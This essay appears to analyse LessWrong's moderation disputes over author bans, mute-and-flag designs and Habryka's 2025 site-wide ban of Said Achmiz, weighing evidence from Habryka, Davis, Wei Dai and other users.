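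By the end of the exchange, Pace said he was coming around to the ignore function a bit. One user reported muting someone in a Discord group with no trouble, although others there still talked to that person. This is only one case, and an author has more reason than a chat member to worry about how not replying looks.

Wei Dai's design dealt with some of Pace's concerns. Readers would know from the flag that the author hadn't seen a comment, and because replies carried the flag too, there would be two conversations on the same page. Habryka doubted that anyone could keep track of who was in which conversation unless the site separated the two visually. But his own drafts of a second section had felt awkward and confusing, and Wei Dai thought a second section was clearly worse. If a muted person replied to someone in the main discussion, the site would have to forbid the reply or move it away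 from its context, and few readers would scroll down to find it.

Wei Dai expected that the people who demanded bans would reject his proposal anyway. He suspected, while admitting that this was uncharitable, that they cared about status or unconsciously wanted to discourage certain criticisms, and that the team went along with this to keep them. His suspicion about the team was plausible, since Habryka had conceded in 2018 that Yudkowsky's demands were a big consideration. But authors can also want to protect the discussion for other people. Habryka said that commenters, too, dislike putting effort into an explanation and getting a sneer in return, and that having to tell other people to be reasonable wears them out. A mute list that protects only the author doesn't solve this problem for commenters.

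For a case like Worley's, mute-and-flag looks like the best of these designs. It would have spared Worley the comments and still let Achmiz answer Worley's question where it was asked. But Habryka would not have been satisfied, because he wanted authors to be able to stop giving critics access to their audience.

### Habryka's evidence

Habryka claimed that bad commenters had driven away many more authors and commenters than bans had driven away good ones. Someone replied that he couldn't possibly know this, especially since the count would have to include people who had never posted. Habryka said he had been working on the problem for almost ten years. He said he had interviewed hundreds of users and talked to nearly every core contributor about posting on the site, and to hundreds of people who had decided to write somewhere else. He had also spoken to people who ran other platforms, large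 and small, and studied LessWrong's own statistics. He was about 85% confident that bad commenters drive away many more good critics than the threat of a ban does, though he said the number would depend on how one defined the claim.

Habryka's conversations gave him much more evidence than anyone else in the argument had. They can show why people say they avoid LessWrong, since he talked to people who had chosen not to post there and not only to those who stayed. They are weaker evidence about critics, because someone who withholds an objection for fear of a ban has no ban to report, and may not want to complain to the person who introduced the feature. Habryka gave no counts for the two groups, and other people might disagree with him about which critics were good.

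The comparison also leaves out alternatives. Authors seldom used their power to ban, so it could easily do less damage than bad commenters do, but still more than a mute list that gave authors most of the same relief.

Habryka also cited the public list of author bans in the moderation log. He said that authors almost never banned anyone, and that in nearly every case on the list he thought the two people were better off keeping their distance. He would have approved almost all of the bans if authors had needed the team's permission. This is good evidence that authors weren't banning their critics in large numbers. But readers could have lost useful criticism even where the two people were better off apart. The list also can't include comments that people decided not to write. If Achmiz's account of the 2018 thread is right, Worley lost a critic by deleting comments and threatening a ban,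 which wouldn't appear on the list.

Wei Dai argued that if hardly anyone banned people, then moderators and voters must be mostly responsible for keeping LessWrong good, and a few bans weren't worth making every critic wonder whether an author would remove their comment. Habryka thought this argument was weak because a site can survive without something and still be worse for lacking it. He believed LessWrong would be a lot better if more authors felt comfortable moderating. In his view, people who opposed the bans scorned anyone who used them. Worley's ban had led to a long public argument about Worley's conduct, and an author who watched it might well have decided to put up with an unpleasant commenter rather than ban them. The low number of bans could therefore reflect fear of the reaction as easily as a lack of need.

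Davis agreed with Wei Dai that author bans censor criticism and leave everyone with a less accurate picture of the world, but he was willing to tolerate them as a practical way for people who disagreed to share a website. He considered writing a public notice telling authors they could ban people from their posts, but decided against it because anything he could honestly write would have done little about the problem Habryka wanted to solve.

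## Whether author bans were enough (August 2025–2026)

On 22 August 2025, Habryka banned Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. About two months earlier, he had thought a site-wide ban would be a mistake. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for roughly seven years trying to turn Achmiz into what he considered a good commenter, and that he was now "declaring defeat". Authors who disliked Achmiz's comments could already ban him from their own posts. Because a site-wide ban also stopped him from commenting on the posts of authors who wanted him there, Habryka had to explain why author bans weren't enough.

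He began with two ways a forum can go wrong. In what he called the sneer attractor, people mock things together without saying exactly what is wrong with them. Each reader fills in a different complaint, so everyone seems to agree and nobody learns anything. He feared that drifting that way would stop people from offering new ideas on LessWrong and that the site would quietly die. In the LinkedIn attractor, people protect one another's reputations. His example was a hospital whose doctors refuse to take part in a trial comparing their effectiveness because the results would hurt their unity.

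Habryka agreed with Achmiz's supporters that his comments helped protect LessWrong from mutual praise, but thought they also moved it substantially toward sneering. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, published on 30 May 2026, Davis objected that Achmiz wasn't sneering, because he was quite willing to say what his problem was and explain it at length. Habryka had himself quoted Achmiz explaining a terse comment when someone asked, so Habryka's case depends less on whether the comments count as sneering than on what happened in the threads that followed.

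### Why Habryka wanted more than author bans

Like Sabien, Habryka thought critics had the easier job. They can leave the conversation at any time without anyone minding, while the author usually feels responsible for answering. Habryka guessed that an answer readers will accept takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. He didn't consider this imbalance a problem among people who trust each other. But he thought a hostile commenter could use it to wear down almost any author, however good the author's work, much as attackers overload a website with requests.

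The author could stop replying, but Habryka, like Pace and Worley, thought readers would hold the silence against the author. He also thought authors got a false impression of the site's views from the votes. People usually upvote an opening question, and fewer vote on each later reply. He believed that about three levels down, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. If the moderators didn't vote, authors would see Achmiz's replies upvoted and their own downvoted. Habryka doesn't look at individual votes, and he said he wasn't confident about this.

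An author who bans Achmiz avoids all of these problems on their own posts, so up to this point Habryka had mostly made a case for author bans. He said he went further because of what happened when authors used them. By his account, the team first asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors owed him answers, then encouraged authors to moderate their own posts. Achmiz responded by claiming that anyone who did so was acting in bad faith and should face social punishment. The team told him to stop and imposed the 2023 rate limit. Habryka wrote that Achmiz behaved better for a few months, then began calling for censure of authors again, most recently after Worley's ban. Habryka considered putting a permanent warning on Achmiz's profile instead, but thought it would prolong the hostility and that many people would find it cruel.

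Habryka justified a heavy penalty with an argument from the economics of crime. To deter someone, the penalty multiplied by the chance of catching them has to exceed what they gain. He thought Achmiz's comments were often aggressive in ways Achmiz could plausibly deny, so moderators had to punish this more harshly than open aggression when they did catch it. But if hidden aggression is hard to prove, moderators are also more likely to see it where there is none, and a harsher penalty does more harm when they are wrong.

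### The duty to answer

Habryka had given Achmiz two weeks to comment under the announcement, and Achmiz replied there. He said that in the thread Habryka cited, he had only argued for his views and had not called on anyone to do anything. He asked what censure he had supposedly demanded, and from whom. In the argument with Benquo that Habryka used as an example of low effort, Achmiz had written more than a dozen further comments totaling almost 6,000 words. Davis found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time.

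Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone who keeps interrupting a mathematics seminar with questions that have easy answers. Achmiz invited readers to look up every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often anyone readily supplied them. That count would be useful but not conclusive, since authors sometimes skip questions they could answer.

Habryka's best evidence that authors couldn't just ignore Achmiz was a 2020 comment by Achmiz, which Habryka had already quoted in the argument over author bans. In it, Achmiz said there was "always an obligation by any author to respond" to simple requests for clarification, such as for a definition or an example. He added that people who lack the time or find commenters exhausting shouldn't post on a discussion forum. Moderators and authors told him in the same thread that LessWrong had no such rule. Habryka thought their replies did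 little good, because most authors would never read that thread and would feel the obligation anyway.

Davis argued that Habryka had quoted the comment out of context. Later on the day he posted it, Achmiz had explained that someone else could answer for the author, a point he repeated in 2025, or that the author could deal with the question in later work. In 2023 he wrote that people should feel comfortable ignoring or downvoting any comment, including his, if they didn't expect a reply to be productive. Habryka linked to the 2020 clarification in a footnote, but few readers of the announcement would have learned from it what Achmiz meant.

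The clarifications give authors less relief than Davis suggests. Davis reconciled the statements by explaining that Achmiz considers simple requests for examples and definitions productive, so he still expects someone to answer them. Achmiz also told Davis that readers will "rightly" judge an author who habitually leaves good criticism unanswered. He was not demanding a reply to every comment, but an author who felt pressure to answer him had largely understood him correctly. Davis's better point was that no rule can stop readers from treating silence as some evidence that the author has no answer, no matter who asked the question.

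### Davis's case for the narrower remedy

Davis wrote that eight users had already banned Achmiz from their posts, and asked why those bans didn't solve the problem. Habryka had complained that Achmiz would not "let authors moderate as they desire". Davis found the wording strange, because the site's software enforces an author ban without the banned person's consent. Achmiz had never tried to get around a ban with a second account.

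The remaining issue was Achmiz's habit of talking about the bans elsewhere. Davis went through the comments that seemed to be in question. Achmiz had argued that author bans let people suppress their critics. On his shortform, he had noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion, posted a comment that a ban had stopped him from submitting, and answered people who were talking about him or wondering what he meant. Davis thought any reasonable person would want to do these things. Achmiz had also examined another user's record of bans, but he stopped when a moderator told him to.

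Habryka wrote that Achmiz and others had called Worley a coward on Achmiz's shortform, an accusation that Davis's list leaves out. One commenter under Davis's essay said it was disingenuous to recommend author bans as an easy remedy while making them as unpleasant as possible to use. Davis answered that authors should be free to ban people and everyone else should be free to criticize them for it, as on Twitter, where people you block can still tell others you were wrong to block them.

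Davis had the better principle, because if nobody may criticize author bans, readers cannot easily find out when authors are misusing them. The moderators could still have forbidden insults without banning Achmiz from the site. Raemon recalled that Achmiz had refused to change his general style but offered to follow particular rules, and that this "sorta worked for awhile". Habryka trusted Achmiz not to post and left the software's ban switched off. Someone who obeys a three-year ban voluntarily would probably also have obeyed a rule against calling authors cowards.

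Davis considered the ratio of effort between asking and answering irrelevant. Checking a claim is usually easier than producing one, so even the best questions tend to take less effort than their answers. He thought honest authors should welcome a question that exposes a flaw, and other users could downvote bad questions. He is right that the ratio doesn't determine a question's merit, but authors have limited time, and Habryka had already argued in June that users seldom downvote bad comments. The ratio is a reason to let authors decide whose questions they will take, and author bans already let them do that.

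It is also unclear how hard the team tried to get authors to moderate. Habryka said it had encouraged them to. Davis replied that it had never actively publicized the power to ban people, as he had suggested in July 2025. Under his essay, the user Romeostevensit defended keeping people like Achmiz away from friends who wear themselves out answering minor objections. When someone asked why those friends couldn't use author bans, Romeostevensit replied, "I didn't know that was a feature", although the settings were by then more than eight years old.

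### Which authors objected to Achmiz

In a footnote to the announcement, Habryka wrote that many top authors had cited Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. Davis looked for public statements and found five authors with clear complaints.

| Author | Complaint | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong because of Achmiz | Banned him from his own posts |
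| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if Achmiz left | Wanted him gone from the site |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Sensed a sneer in comments on their own and others' posts | Thanked the moderators for the site-wide ban |
| DirectedEvolution | Counted Achmiz among three people who made the site worse for them | Opposed banning people from the site for causing discomfort |
| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions among the most off-putting things about LessWrong | Thought author bans seemed a good solution |

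Only two of the five wanted or welcomed Achmiz's removal from the site, and Achmiz argued that van Nostrand's opinion shouldn't count because she was or had been a moderator. A year after complaining, Gloor added that he had since liked several of Achmiz's comments and remembered none that bothered him. Sabien is the only clear case of an author who withheld work, and he did so for a reason that an author ban addresses: he told Achmiz that "there was no way to prevent you" from joining the discussion.

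Habryka had named other authors in June 2025, including Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, and said there were dozens more. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz. He had heard that Achmiz was very confrontational but couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Habryka said that Achmiz's name had come up in a conversation with Alexander around 2019, and guessed that Alexander had forgotten. Asked again in May 2026, Alexander said he didn't remember and basically trusted Habryka.

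Falkovich had written in 2018 that he used to find Achmiz disagreeable, but his feelings "flipped entirely to become positive" once he learned that Achmiz was being disagreeable on purpose. Habryka called this case complicated and said Falkovich might have complained to him before writing that comment, though Habryka would be a little surprised if so. Even if Habryka remembered both conversations correctly, neither man was a good example of an author whom Achmiz was still discouraging in 2025. Davis concluded that nobody could rely on the dozens of unnamed cases either.

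That is slightly overstated, because Raemon had made his own count in 2023. He recalled complaints from seven users outside the moderation team, each with more than 2,000 karma. One said Achmiz was the reason they had left, and three or four others called him a central example of something that made them participate less. Nobody outside the team can check these reports, but they don't depend on Habryka's memory. They are good evidence that Achmiz put off several established users, but weaker evidence for a site-wide ban, since anyone with that much karma could have banned him from all their posts.

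Habryka said that none of this had decided the matter and that he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Under the announcement, Pace likewise described the complaints as a sign of the problem rather than the problem itself. Davis replied that if Achmiz's comments threatened the site as much as Habryka believed, we would expect authors to complain, so missing or mistaken complaints should make Habryka less sure. Habryka can consistently say that he didn't need the complaints to reach his decision, but they are still relevant to whether it was right.

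### Sting's question

In early September 2025, a user called Sting asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka unlisted the post, so that people could reach it only through a direct link, and moved the question into the comments on his announcement. He had written in the announcement that users who disagreed with a moderation decision could make a post about it. He now said he wanted to avoid a series of separate posts reopening the dispute. He had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement to prevent this, and expected that allowing many new posts would take him another 100.

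Sting pointed out that the question met the criteria for a personal blog post. It had 48 karma from 19 votes. Habryka answered that the team fairly routinely moved and merged comment threads. In May 2026 Davis searched the site's data and found 80 unlisted posts, mostly test pages, mathematical appendices and posts that broke the rules on AI-written text. He found no other case of moderators unlisting an established user's personal post over the user's objections.

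Habryka had a fair reason to want the discussion in one place, where people would see the earlier answers. But Sting was asking for evidence behind a claim Habryka had made, and Habryka decided how visible the question would be. Wei Dai had objected to author bans because they put authors in that position. Moderators did let Davis publish his 18,000-word essay as a separate post, so they weren't hiding all criticism of the ban.

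### Replies to Davis

In replies to Davis's essay, users reported harm from both Achmiz's comments and the ban. One user said they commented more now that Achmiz wouldn't make them regret it. Another said they kept putting off a long post about language models because they expected nobody to question it, and that the ban discouraged them far more than Achmiz ever would have. Habryka pointed out that Achmiz hardly ever commented on AI. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the institute Yudkowsky founded, said that Achmiz was far above average at specific criticism and that she had got less value from LessWrong in the past year, though she wasn't sure how much the ban had to do with it.

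Habryka had used Benquo's frustration as an example and, in the announcement, quoted a post in which Benquo called Achmiz annoying and rude. Benquo nevertheless agreed with most of Davis's essay and described the ban as giving in to threats from people whose feelings are supposed to matter. Habryka denied that hurt feelings were the issue.

Vaniver, who sits on the board of the organization that runs LessWrong, defended the ban by comparing the site to the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in seventeenth-century England. He thought the Society succeeded partly because its members cared about manners, which kept people coming to meetings and supplying data. In his view, Davis and Achmiz ignored some downsides of criticism that a forum has to weigh against the benefits. Davis answered that people can learn to take criticism, and that a community devoted to reasoning well should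 expect them to. Vaniver asked how he explained the decline of the old LessWrong. Davis admitted he had no good explanation, but said the decline had many causes and the team could have tried less damaging remedies first.

Anna Salamon, whose essay had inspired the relaunch, supported the moderators' authority to ban Achmiz but said she liked the site better with him. In their place, she would have told people to downvote him or ban him from their posts. She also gave reasons why this might not be enough. Authors might not realize they wanted to ban him until after a long, draining argument. Even after a ban, he could start a thread about their work elsewhere, and readers who didn't follow it might conclude that the work was in dispute. Davis replied that authors with their own websites can't control what people write on other sites, and that LessWrong shouldn't give its authors more control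 than that.

Salamon suggested solving the first problem by banning Achmiz from everyone's posts by default and letting individual authors invite him back. Raemon had given authors a similar choice in 2023 by letting them exempt their posts from the rate limit. Under Salamon's version, new authors wouldn't have had to discover the settings or risk a public argument by using them, and Davis, who valued Achmiz's criticism, could have invited him back. Achmiz could still have written about other people's posts on his shortform, so the moderators would have needed to decide what he could say there.
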